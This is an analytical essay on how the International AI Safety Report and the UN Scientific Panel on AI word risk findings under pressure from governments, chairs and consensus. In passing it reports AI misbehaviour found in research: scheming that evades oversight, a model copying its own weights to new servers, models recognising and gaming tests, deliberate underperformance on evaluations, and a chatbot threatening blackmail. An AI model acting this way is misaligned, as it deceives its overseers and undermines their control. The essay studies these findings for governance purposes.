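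Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. It said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one person without withholding its support from the other 39. Individual governments therefore have little control over who sits on the Panel, while the Secretary-General, who draws up the list, has much more.

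Reappointment could give governments some influence over serving members. The zero draft allowed members to renew their three-year terms once, but the final resolution does not mention renewal. A member who expects to leave in February 2029 has less reason to please the government that nominated them than one who hopes for a second term.

The United Kingdom's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedure.

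### Money, staff and renewal

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which means without a new budget. It encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, and required these to be public. Velasco and colleagues contrast the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which has stable funding from the regular UN budget, with the IPCC, which depends partly on voluntary donors, who may influence its priorities or timetable. The UN Panel's arrangement is closer to the IPCC's.

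In June Bengio told the General Assembly that the UN panel's April meeting in Madrid had been vital to the *Preliminary Report*, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings. Refusing to pay doesn't give a government the power to edit the text. But if the panel's forty members meet only online, they may find it harder to resolve their disagreements, and may leave out the most difficult subjects.

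Governments also argued about who should provide the Panel's staff. The zero draft named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. According to Oweke, member states were unwilling to give the task to the Office and turned to a working group of many UN agencies. He says agencies are competing for mandates as donations shrink, and lobbying governments to strengthen their own. Dividing the work makes it harder for any one agency to steer the Panel, but it may leave its members with less help checking a long report.

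Governments' strongest influence is probably the decision on the Panel's future. Up to the second revision, governments planned only a review. Since the third, the text has provided that the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. It does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The 82nd session opens in September 2027, four months after the Panel's next annual report is due, so governments will probably judge the Panel largely by that report. Members could tone it down to avoid annoying governments that want to hear about the benefits of AI, or they could make it more alarming because a bland report would give governments little reason to pay for another.

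The AI Safety Report depends mainly on the UK, which sponsors and hosts it, and no assembly votes on its renewal. If UK ministers lost interest before the participating countries found the report a permanent home, it could lose its staff. The people who work on it therefore have some reason not to embarrass the UK, although the UK has no formal power over the text.

The UK has also tried to secure other governments' support without asking for their approval. In its list of the Expert Advisory Panel's members, the UK government states that they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Nominees can give their views on the report and are expected to promote it, but they don't vote on it. If this wins as much acceptance as line-by-line approval, the over-caution that approval causes is unnecessary. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on acceptance either.

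### Signs of influence on the wording

No published evidence links any of these levers to any wording in either AI body's reports. That is weak reassurance, because neither body has to publish its drafts, and influence through the choice of members or an author's worry about renewal would not appear as an edit. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the UN Panel distinguishes governments' "interest" in its work from "interference". She listed safeguards, including confidentiality and strict limits on who can see its documents and attend its meetings. These protect the members from pressure, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check her account.

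At the June meeting, India asked for "equal attention" to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI. The developing countries as a group asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, and the EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs. These comments cannot have changed the *Preliminary Report* much, because the Panel published it twelve days later and the co-chairs already spoke of it as written at the meeting.

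Bengio replied that the Panel does not make recommendations and that he agreed with India about keeping to the mandate. Since the resolution already required a non-prescriptive report, his answer is poor evidence of government pressure. Ressa said that members from developing countries had argued for attention to AI's opportunities. They may have held the same view as their governments without anyone telling them to.

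The Panel's choice of subject for its September brief is some evidence against government control. The subject, loss of control over AI agents, was not on the EU's list or among the possible briefs that Ressa mentioned in reply. The members apparently chose it because of what had happened at OpenAI that summer. The annual report due in May 2027 will allow a better test, since the Panel will have had almost a year to consider what governments said in June. Milder findings on risk would be a sign of over-caution if no new evidence justified them, but a longer section on opportunities would not be a sign by itself.

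## What happens to disagreement when the chair decides

If the chair's power to overrule advisers removes the pressure to weaken wording, the published editions of the AI Safety Report should contain firm statements and, occasionally, a recorded objection to one of them.

### Two notes from Ireland

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) contains two notes under the heading "Differing views". Both came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and then deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a research funder. None of the other 31 advisers recorded an objection.

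In one note Seoighe called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future as open, but thought its language could give the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken its effect on policymakers. He feared that too much alarm would lead to inaction, whereas critics of the IPCC expect inaction when warnings are too mild. He was asking for milder language and did not dispute any particular finding. In Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, an interview from shortly before publication, he called the report crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate AI.

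The only adviser on record as finding the tone too dark also wanted the report to cover more risks. In his other note, he asked for later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission".

The January 2025 report may partly address Seoighe's complaint about tone. The interim report had already stated that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", and the new edition added that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". This is close to what he had feared, though there is no evidence that his note prompted the change. He had also asked for wider coverage, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and left broader concerns, including human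 rights, to other assessments such as the UN Panel's.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition has a section for differing views, so any recorded objection would have to be in a footnote. The advisers may have been satisfied, or the chair may have already changed the sentences they disliked. In 2026 they may not have had the right to a footnote, since the UK wrote the rule allowing them for the first report only.

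The notes are also a biased sample because they record only requests the chair refused. Suppose advisers ask the chair to soften ten sentences and he agrees to nine. The appendix will show one objection, and the chair will seem to have held firm, although nine sentences are weaker than the writers wanted. Two notes in three editions therefore show that the chair sometimes refuses, but not how often he agrees.

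### Loss of control in three editions

Changes in the text itself are better evidence. The 2025 edition calls the probability of losing control over AI systems "particularly contested" compared with several other risks, so pressure to soften the wording should be easiest to see in the passages on that risk. The executive summaries describe it as follows.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
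|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Potential future scenarios" | "Hypothetical future scenarios" | "Scenarios" |
| Current systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | The same | They "lack the capabilities"; no mention of consensus |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | Experts disagree about plausibility and timing | Views range from implausible to likely within several years | Not described |
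| Direction of the evidence | Some experts think work on autonomous AI could lead to loss of control | "Modest" advances in relevant capabilities | Relevant capabilities are improving, and models more often recognise tests and find loopholes in them |

The wording about how AI systems behave became firmer. The 2024 summary only reported what some experts believed about future systems. The UK government's 2025 edition cited a test, commissioned by OpenAI, in which the company's o1 model showed "the basic capabilities needed to do simple [...] scheming", which means pursuing goals by evading human oversight. The 2026 summary described models that can detect when someone is testing them, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

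The reassuring statement became firmer too. The two earlier summaries reported a broad consensus that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk, while the 2026 summary says so without mentioning a consensus. In the chapter behind it, Bengio and colleagues explain that models which misbehave in the laboratory "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". One model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it works) to new servers when it had the chance. But a loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over long periods outside the laboratory, which the 2026 edition says current systems cannot do.

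The 2025 summary was the most informative of the three on likelihood. It reported that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. A text limited to what everyone accepted would have left out the experts at both ends. However, the summary gave no indication of how many experts hold each view.

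The 2026 summary omits this range, which the previous edition included. A minister who reads only the summary won't learn that some experts expected loss of control within years, or that others thought the idea implausible. Because the omission removes both extremes, it isn't clearly over-cautious.

The chapters changed in a similar way, with the advice to act becoming slightly stronger and the statement about timing becoming vaguer. The 2025 edition said that systems were unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless AI progress was extremely rapid, in which case the possibility could not be ruled out. The 2026 edition called the timeline "uncertain". It also said that policymakers "must prepare" for the risk, where the 2025 edition had called preparing for it "a key challenge".

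No edition of the AI Safety Report gives its own probability for loss of control. For the general pace of AI progress, the 2026 edition offers forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. It could have done the same for loss of control, but instead it lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about the relevant capabilities as a gap in the evidence. The report leaves out a disputed number, as the IPCC did in its work on ice sheets, even though it has no approval session where governments could block one.

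Bengio used his freedom more visibly in January 2025. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that o3 had done much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. He wrote that progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and told readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. He also said there was no public information on what o3 could do in the real world. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree to a comparable addition to an approved summary.

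### The American withdrawal

The United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition, though Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce had sat on the Expert Advisory Panel for both earlier editions. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating countries in 2026, down from 30 the year before, and the United States is the only one missing. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

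The reason is unclear. US officials may have disliked the content, but their government was also leaving other international bodies that winter, including the World Health Organization. It had already shown little enthusiasm for AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

Under rules like the IPCC's, a US delegation with that view could have held up the summary, but here it could comment and then leave. The other 29 countries stayed, and the report came out before the summit in Delhi that February. If the US did ask for milder language on loss of control, the request did not prevent the firmer sentences about models that recognise tests.

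The withdrawal was still a loss, because most of the leading AI developers are American and their government is best placed to act on the findings. Bengio himself said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

Readers also learn less from the departure than they would have from a footnote. Seoighe stated his objections in his notes, so anyone can reread the interim report and decide whether he was right. Nobody outside the process knows which sentences, if any, the US would not accept.

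A government can pressure a chair who badly wants it to stay by threatening to leave, but it loses that leverage once it leaves. The worst case for the AI Safety Report would be that the chair softened several passages to keep a country from leaving and it left anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out for 2026 because nobody has published the drafts or the US comments.

### Pressures short of a veto

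The UK government's principles include a duty to seek consensus first. This matters because the discussions are private and only a failure to agree leaves a record. Weaker wording has the same advantage in these discussions as in an IPCC session, because advisers who think the danger is large can accept it too.

Bengio has reasons to compromise even where he doesn't have to. Each edition came out in time for an international summit, with forewords by ministers from the UK and a second country, usually the summit's host. The second country was South Korea for the interim report, France for the 2025 edition and India for the 2026 edition. A chair who wants a minister's foreword and the continued help of thirty governments can't ignore all their complaints. There is no sign that a foreword depended on a change in the text, but such a bargain would be hard to detect.

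The number of reviewers has also grown quickly. Bengio wrote in 2024 that he had excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. The 2025 edition had reviewers from 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations. The 2026 edition had reviewers from 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations, as well as about 70 informal reviewers.

The UK government claims on its page for the 2025 edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also says there that the chair and writers considered all feedback and "included it where needed", which is influence in the ordinary sense. The claim is more plausible if it means that reviewers could not insist on changes.

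Adding reviewers does not necessarily make a report milder. Some reviewers, such as SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, work on severe risks and may well have asked for stronger warnings. No company reviewed the interim report and 14 reviewed the 2025 edition, yet the 2025 summary added a statement that some experts consider loss of control likely. If the companies pushed for softer language on loss of control, they did not get it in the summary.

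Unintended pressure towards caution may matter more than deliberate pressure. Reviewers tend to ask what evidence supports "likely", but few ask the same about "could". A writer with hundreds of comments to answer before a summit can therefore settle many of them by choosing the weaker word.

### The charge of alarmism

A chair who doesn't have to give way to doubters could also overstate a risk. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Yann LeCun, agrees and has been one of the report's senior advisers since the 2025 edition. LeCun has called such fears "complete B.S." and is not listed as a contributor to any edition.

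The chair picks the writers and the scope, so his own concerns can affect the report before anyone argues over a sentence. The UK government's 2025 edition left the benefits of AI, which it called "vast", outside its scope. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and so gave more of its space to the dangers that worry Bengio most. Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit it, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. New writers came from Forethought and Apollo Research, which both work on severe risks from advanced AI.

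Critics can also point to the text. The interim report's conclusion says the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That is close to a recommendation, which the rules forbade. The 2025 and 2026 editions both quote an early chatbot that told a philosophy professor "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". This memorable story is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would escape human control. The 2026 edition also mentions research on AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, works on such systems.

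The usual reply is that the contributors disagree with one another. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote for the 2025 and 2026 editions, is well known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. His co-author on that argument, Arvind Narayanan, has been a senior adviser to all three editions. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects only modest economic gains from AI over the next decade, advised on the last two. Princeton publicised its part in the 2025 edition in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

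This reply is weak, because a list of names does not show who wrote the disputed passages or who won the arguments. But the chair had some reason to listen to Kapoor, because he was a prominent sceptic and could have damaged the report by publicly taking his name off it.

The reassuring findings in the text are a better defence of the chair, who could have cut them to frighten readers. The UK government's 2025 edition warned that some of the mathematical models behind worries about loss of control "wrongly assume" that an AI system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. The same chapter noted that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that studies in Denmark and the United States had found no link between AI and overall employment.

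The warnings about biological weapons also followed the evidence. Bengio's interim report found "no strong evidence" that the systems of 2024 posed this risk. The 2026 edition gave a stronger warning, citing several companies that had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. If Bengio's personal fears had shaped the warnings, the stronger one would probably have come first.

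So far, the case for a tilt is stronger for the report's choice of subjects than for the wording of its findings. But the chair's authority could equally be used to tilt the report the other way. A future chair who shared LeCun's view could choose different writers and tone down the chapter on loss of control, and an adviser who thought the result too mild could only ask for a footnote.

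## Whether agreement among forty experts brings the pressure back

A chair who settles every dispute can tilt a report towards his own views, but no member of the UN Panel can do that alone, because forty people answer for the text. Their search for agreement may, however, bring back some of the pressure that a chair can ignore. In June 2026, before the *Preliminary Report* came out, Maria Ressa warned the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost", according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. She said that when forty scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and that the most contested findings take the most evidence and negotiation. She told governments that they would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

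When a reporter compared the Panel with the IPCC at the launch on 1 July, Bengio described a different pressure. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the Panel to separate science from policy. That separation keeps delegates out of the drafting, but it does not address disagreements among the members.

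### What "broad consensus" requires

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims a "broad consensus" for the *Preliminary Report*, but this does not require any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the Panel, has almost the same disclaimer, with the same odd word. But the earlier body called its standard a "majority consensus". A majority of forty is at least 21, whereas "broad" does not specify a number. The Panel's members may have wanted a stricter standard, or they may just have preferred the word "broad".

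At the launch, Ressa described an even stricter standard of agreement, calling the text "the minimum we all agree on". But the disclaimer would have been unnecessary if all forty members had agreed to every sentence.

A simple model shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose the forty members can word a warning at any strength from 0 to 100, and each will accept wording up to some limit. The limits fall at random along the scale, and the members publish the strongest wording that enough of them accept.

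| Who must accept the wording | Average strength |
|---|---|
| All forty members | 2 |
| 36 of 40 | 12 |
| 30 of 40 | 27 |
| 21 of 40, a bare majority | 49 |
| One chair | 50 |

(The *k*th lowest of forty random limits lies on average at 100*k*/41. For 36 members to accept a wording, it can't be stronger than the fifth lowest limit.)

Allowing four members to disagree makes the wording about five times as strong, though it is still weak. Requiring a bare majority produces nearly the same average strength as letting a single chair decide, but the chair's decision is much less predictable. One person's limit is below 25 or above 75 half the time, while the middle of forty limits is rarely more than 15 points from 50.

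Real experts have read many of the same studies, so their limits lie closer together and the choice of rule matters less. The model also assumes nobody rejects a wording for being too weak. A member who thinks a danger is grave might refuse to sign a weak sentence about it, and then the others would have to compromise too.

Outsiders don't know how the Panel handles either kind of objection. At the June meeting, the EU asked how the report would reflect scientific disagreements, and the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Ressa replied that any member can challenge the language, add evidence or record that they can't support a wording, and that this dissent "stays visible". The published report records no dissent, so it must be visible only to the other members. Neither co-chair addressed the UK's question in their closing answers.

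The Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure since then. It has issued one thematic brief, the September one on AI agents. In its press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its "first comprehensive report" for 2027. The *Preliminary Report* is therefore the only broad text available for testing the effect of consensus.

### How many people argued over a sentence

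The model may overstate how many people had to agree. Bengio told the General Assembly that the members had divided into seven working groups after ranking the subjects they felt best placed to write about. The groups averaged just under six people each. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and all forty met weekly. After their April meeting in Madrid, the members also set up a smaller editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text, with at least one volunteer from each working group.

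Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half. Few members can have examined every sentence on seven subjects in that time, so many findings probably needed the active agreement of only about six people. If each person has a 99% chance of accepting a sentence, as in the earlier calculation, a group of six accepts it 94% of the time, compared with 67% for all forty. An economist would probably defer to the health specialists on triage tools, but more of the forty are likely to have opinions on whether people could lose control of AI, so the pressure to compromise should be strongest there.

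The text is uneven, as one would expect from this way of working. In the chapter on evidence, the members write that AI models "may understand when they are being tested", but in the executive summary they treat this ability as a fact and say it is growing. Somebody would probably have noticed the discrepancy if forty people had argued over each line.

The members also kept several strong statements. They write that researchers increasingly observe AI deception in practice, and that existing evaluations "systematically" mismeasure the risks of AI agents. They would have struggled to publish either statement if every doubter had had a veto.

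On at least one point, though, the agreed text is weaker than what a co-chair said in public. Twelve days before publication, Bengio told the General Assembly that AI had passed a threshold, with non-experts now able to use the most advanced systems to launch cyberattacks. In the executive summary, the Panel described this as a future possibility, writing under "Looking ahead" that advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI. The weaker version may be right, because the report describes what the best systems can do but cites no experiment in which novices used them to carry out an attack.

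Ressa also went further than the agreed text. In the press release she called the risks "to our species" too high, while the report warns of "catastrophic outcomes" without discussing human survival. The co-chairs were free to give their own opinions in speeches and press statements, so these differences don't prove that the others held them back, but they give some idea of what Ressa meant by a floor.

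### Two reports on the same dangers

The two AI bodies published on many of the same dangers five months apart. If needing forty people to agree weakens warnings, the UN text should be milder.

| Subject | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber use | Criminals and state-linked attackers use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more | Criminals and "bad actors" use AI to assist attacks; new models find flaws that people had missed for decades |
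| Biological misuse | Developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed; the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Reliability of safety tests | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed | Models can recognise tests and mislead evaluators; companies design most of the methods |

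On cyberattacks, the Panel had newer and more alarming evidence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With help from advanced models, it fixed 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a "1,000% surge", but its own figures give an increase of at least 1,300%. It understated the trend, though apparently by mistake.

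None of this appears in the executive summary. A minister who reads only those pages will learn that criminals use AI to assist in cyberattacks, but not that AI models had begun to find flaws that decades of human review had missed. When an IPCC finding appears in a chapter but not in the summary, critics suspect that a government removed it. No government could edit this summary, so the members must have left the results out themselves, whether because of haste, lack of space or disagreement about how significant they were.

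The UN Panel's claim that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse is stronger than the companies' admission that they could not rule out a danger. But the Panel does not cite the studies behind its claim, so readers can't check it or judge how large the effect is. It also leaves out the companies' decision to add safeguards, even though Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on the AI Safety Report's synthesis of risks.

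That omission is the most plausible case of over-caution in the comparison. The information was public, and it would have helped a minister understand why people who have tested these systems are worried. Still, a company that can't rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. The Panel's members may have thought that repeating the companies' worries would mislead readers.

The Panel is bolder on safety tests. It adds that AI systems may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, on a person's instructions or on their own. It also explains that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in an AI system's safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill. The Panel cites the AI Safety Report for this last point, however, so the two bodies did not reach it independently.

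There is no consistent softening across the three subjects, but the comparison can't show that consensus had no effect. Ressa said the Panel's figures ran through May, so the UN text covers several months of developments after the AI Safety Report. The newer evidence may have strengthened the text while negotiation weakened it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The documents also differ in length and purpose. The Panel covered subjects from farming to child safety in 46 pages before its references, for readers in every UN member state. The AI Safety Report is several times as long and covers a much narrower subject. Bengio also led both, so his judgement may explain some of the similarities.

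A fairer test would be to ask each member privately for an estimate before the negotiations begin.

### The promise of balance

The Panel can keep its promise of a "balanced" analysis, free of undue optimism or pessimism, without giving equal space to good and bad news. If nine-tenths of the evidence on a subject were alarming, a balanced account would be mostly alarming too.

In practice, authors who have promised balance may feel that each danger needs a benefit beside it. The executive summary has something of this pattern. It calls the potential benefits of AI "enormous" before it turns to the risks, and it describes two of the supporting facts more favourably than the main text does:

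- The summary claims a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery in automated laboratories. The main text claims a more than tenfold increase in the amount of data these laboratories produce. More data need not lead to discoveries at the same rate.
- The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, as evidence that technology creates work. According to the main text, roughly 60% of employment *in the United States* was in jobs that had not existed in 1940.

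Overstating the benefits can mislead a minister much as understating the risks can, because both make the dangers look small compared with the benefits. But the report also overstates a risk. In one chapter the Panel writes that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) have "heavily influenced" elections, while in a later box it reports that experts disagree about whether recent cases involved AI interference at all. Mistakes in both directions suggest hurried editing more than a wish to please optimists.

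The main text often handles benefits with care. For example, it reports both the gains and a later drawback from an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than pupils without AI, and those who used a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. When the researchers later tested the pupils, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse.

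### What the Panel may not assess

The General Assembly's exclusion of military AI affects more than the Panel's coverage of weapons. Near the end of the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel says chemical and biological misuse is also outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

The resolution doesn't mention chemical or biological technology, so the members drew this conclusion themselves. The conclusion is reasonable, but it means the Panel can assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen but not whether it would help an army do the same, although an army has more money, better laboratories and more trained staff. The report's one direct statement about the scale of the biological risk therefore concerns only "non-State actors".

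The line is even harder to draw for cyberattacks. If a government's hackers shut down a foreign hospital, people could argue about whether that was a military act. Bengio told the General Assembly that the Panel had kept away from military applications, but that criminals and terrorists could use the same abilities. The AI Safety Report lists state-linked attackers among those already using AI, while the UN Panel writes of criminals, "bad actors" and "private actors". The Panel may have left states out because of its mandate, or because its members did not want to accuse the governments that appointed them.

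The Panel excludes military AI openly, under a separate heading, which need not mislead anyone. But it does not mention the exclusion in the executive summary, where it writes that the report focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Someone who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that the experts did not consider military AI one of them.

### Too smooth and too alarming

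A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the Panel of hiding disagreement. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the Panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus", although its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Virginia Dignum had encountered the problem as a member of the advisory body that proposed the Panel. She described that body's report as a majority consensus.

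They also objected to the Panel's priorities. In their view, the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and gives much less attention to the widespread harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members, though they did not doubt these members' integrity. They wanted the Panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its subjects.

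These two charges suggest opposite errors. If forty people smooth over their disagreements, they should weaken the most disputed claims most, and claims about catastrophe are among the most disputed in AI. The first charge therefore suggests that the Panel understated catastrophic risk, while the second is that it gave this risk too much prominence.

Both could be true, because choosing a subject and wording a sentence are separate decisions. A few determined members can get a subject into the report, and the others can then insist on vague language about it. The executive summary's warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" would fit this explanation, since it is prominent but includes no probability or date.

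The section on the future of AI strongly supports the first charge. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of one, while others expect its exponential progress to continue. He said that the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. But the section lists short-, medium- and long-term stages that end with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", and it includes no path on which progress stalls. Leaving out the disagreement made the text bolder. Consensus weakens a claim only if doubters insist on weaker wording. If they are absent or busy with another chapter, their view can be left out, and the claim will look more certain than it is.

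Other parts of the report show disagreement clearly. In the economics section, the lowest estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while one scenario has output rising tenfold and wages falling sharply. The members explain that these forecasts depend on different assumptions, and they don't try to merge them. The smoothing that Tucker and colleagues describe may therefore reflect the habits of particular working groups more than a rule of the whole Panel.

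The second charge is harder to support from the text. Of the eight main findings in the chapter on evidence, only two are mainly about the most capable systems, one on the difficulty of measuring them and one on AI agents. The others concern the concentration of power, inequality between countries and languages, the capacity to shape AI, the conditions for using it well, the information people rely on, and human rights. The charge fits the publicity better. On its web page for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

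The Panel could also answer with its list of evidence gaps, which names seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Five of them concern the kinds of effects that Tucker and colleagues wanted to see more of:

- productivity across whole economies
- jobs
- energy, water and other resources
- the supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware
- people's autonomy and relations with one another

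A body that may only assess existing research cannot write much about a harm that few people have studied. On this reading, the harm gets little coverage because there is little evidence about it, and stronger claims would have overstated that evidence.

This answer is incomplete. The list shows where researchers lack knowledge, but not where the forty members looked at the same evidence and disagreed. The Panel also didn't treat all poorly understood subjects alike. Bengio told the General Assembly that scientists did not yet know how to make sure that AI systems follow instructions. The Panel calls this an unsolved problem elsewhere in the report but leaves it off the list of gaps. It discusses the danger at length despite the thin evidence, so thin evidence can't fully explain why other subjects stayed in the background.

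Tucker and colleagues also criticised the Panel for warning that developers test their own systems and then relying on the developers' results. The box on cyberattacks, for example, rests largely on Anthropic's account of its own model. A company may exaggerate the abilities of a product it sells, so relying on its results could make a report too alarming as easily as too mild. Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments filter the Panel's work, although the Panel's FAQ page had already ruled out UN approval.

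Two of their proposals would directly address the pressure from consensus. The Panel would state its threshold for consensus and publish competing scientific views with the basis for each. A member who can include a different view in the report has less reason to insist on weaker wording, and readers would see the higher estimates as well as the lowest.

They also want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. Publishing these could work against the other two proposals. Members who expect their governments, employers or colleagues to read what they say may keep an alarming estimate or an unpopular doubt to themselves.

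## Whether published evidence can keep up with AI

An assessment can understate a growing risk even if nobody has toned down its wording. Both AI bodies summarise research that others have published, and those studies describe the systems available for testing at the time. If AI improves quickly, an accurate summary of last year's studies will make this year's systems look less capable than they are.

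The size of the error depends on how old the evidence is and how fast the subject changes. If an ability doubles every *T* months, a figure that is *L* months old is too low by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*T*. Suppose researchers test a system in October, an assessment cites their result in February, and a minister reads it the following December. The result is then 14 months old, and it is too low by a factor of four if the ability doubles every seven months, or about 11 if it doubles every four.

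Delay matters much less for most climate measurements than for AI. The planet has been warming by roughly 0.2 °C a decade, so a temperature measured seven years ago is now about 0.14 °C too low. An AI ability that doubled every seven months would grow 4,096-fold in that time.

Old evidence can also make a problem look worse than it is. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have become less likely to make up facts and harder to trick into producing harmful material. A study from two years ago would overstate both problems.

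Authors can limit the error by giving the date of a result and the direction of the trend. The UN Panel does this for several tests in the *Preliminary Report*. It reports that the best models now score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, up from 36% in 2023.

Authors can also warn readers that a result is out of date. The Panel cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills on which AI agents beat human researchers at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024, so the result was about 20 months old when the Panel cited it. The Panel does not give that date, but it warns that AI has improved since and advises readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

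### Deadlines and publication cycles

The IPCC sets a cutoff date for the papers its reports can cite. The physical climate volume of the sixth assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. The cutoffs for the other two volumes were that September and October, and each of the three volumes came out about six months after its cutoff. The Synthesis Report of March 2023 drew on these volumes, so some of its newest evidence was already two years old.

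| | Deadline for evidence | Published | Age of the newest evidence in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical climate | January 2021 | August 2021 | 5 years 8 months |
| AI Safety Report, second edition | End of November 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months |
| UN Panel, *Preliminary Report* | May 2026 | July 2026 | 4 months |

The IPCC sets a deadline for new papers because thousands of reviewers comment on its drafts, and they can't check a paper added after the last round. But the deadline causes the most trouble on subjects where knowledge is changing fastest. The 2007 report, for example, left rapid ice loss out of its sea-level range partly because much of the research was so new.

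The IPCC can publish special reports between its main volumes, but these can take years. Governments at the Paris climate conference asked for the report on 1.5 °C of warming in December 2015, and it came out in October 2018. Since 2023, climate scientists led by Piers Forster have published yearly updates of the IPCC's main measurements without going through the IPCC. The updates are called *Indicators of Global Climate Change*.

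The AI bodies work much faster than the IPCC. The UK government planned two versions of the first AI Safety Report within 2024, and the second came only a month late. The report can also cite papers that no journal has reviewed, which can save further months. The UN Panel promises to update its findings during the year and writes that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

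These deadlines limit only how recent the newest source in each report can be. The reports still use older studies where nobody has done a newer one, so a report with a May deadline can still rely on a finding from 2024.

### Two versions of the evidence dilemma

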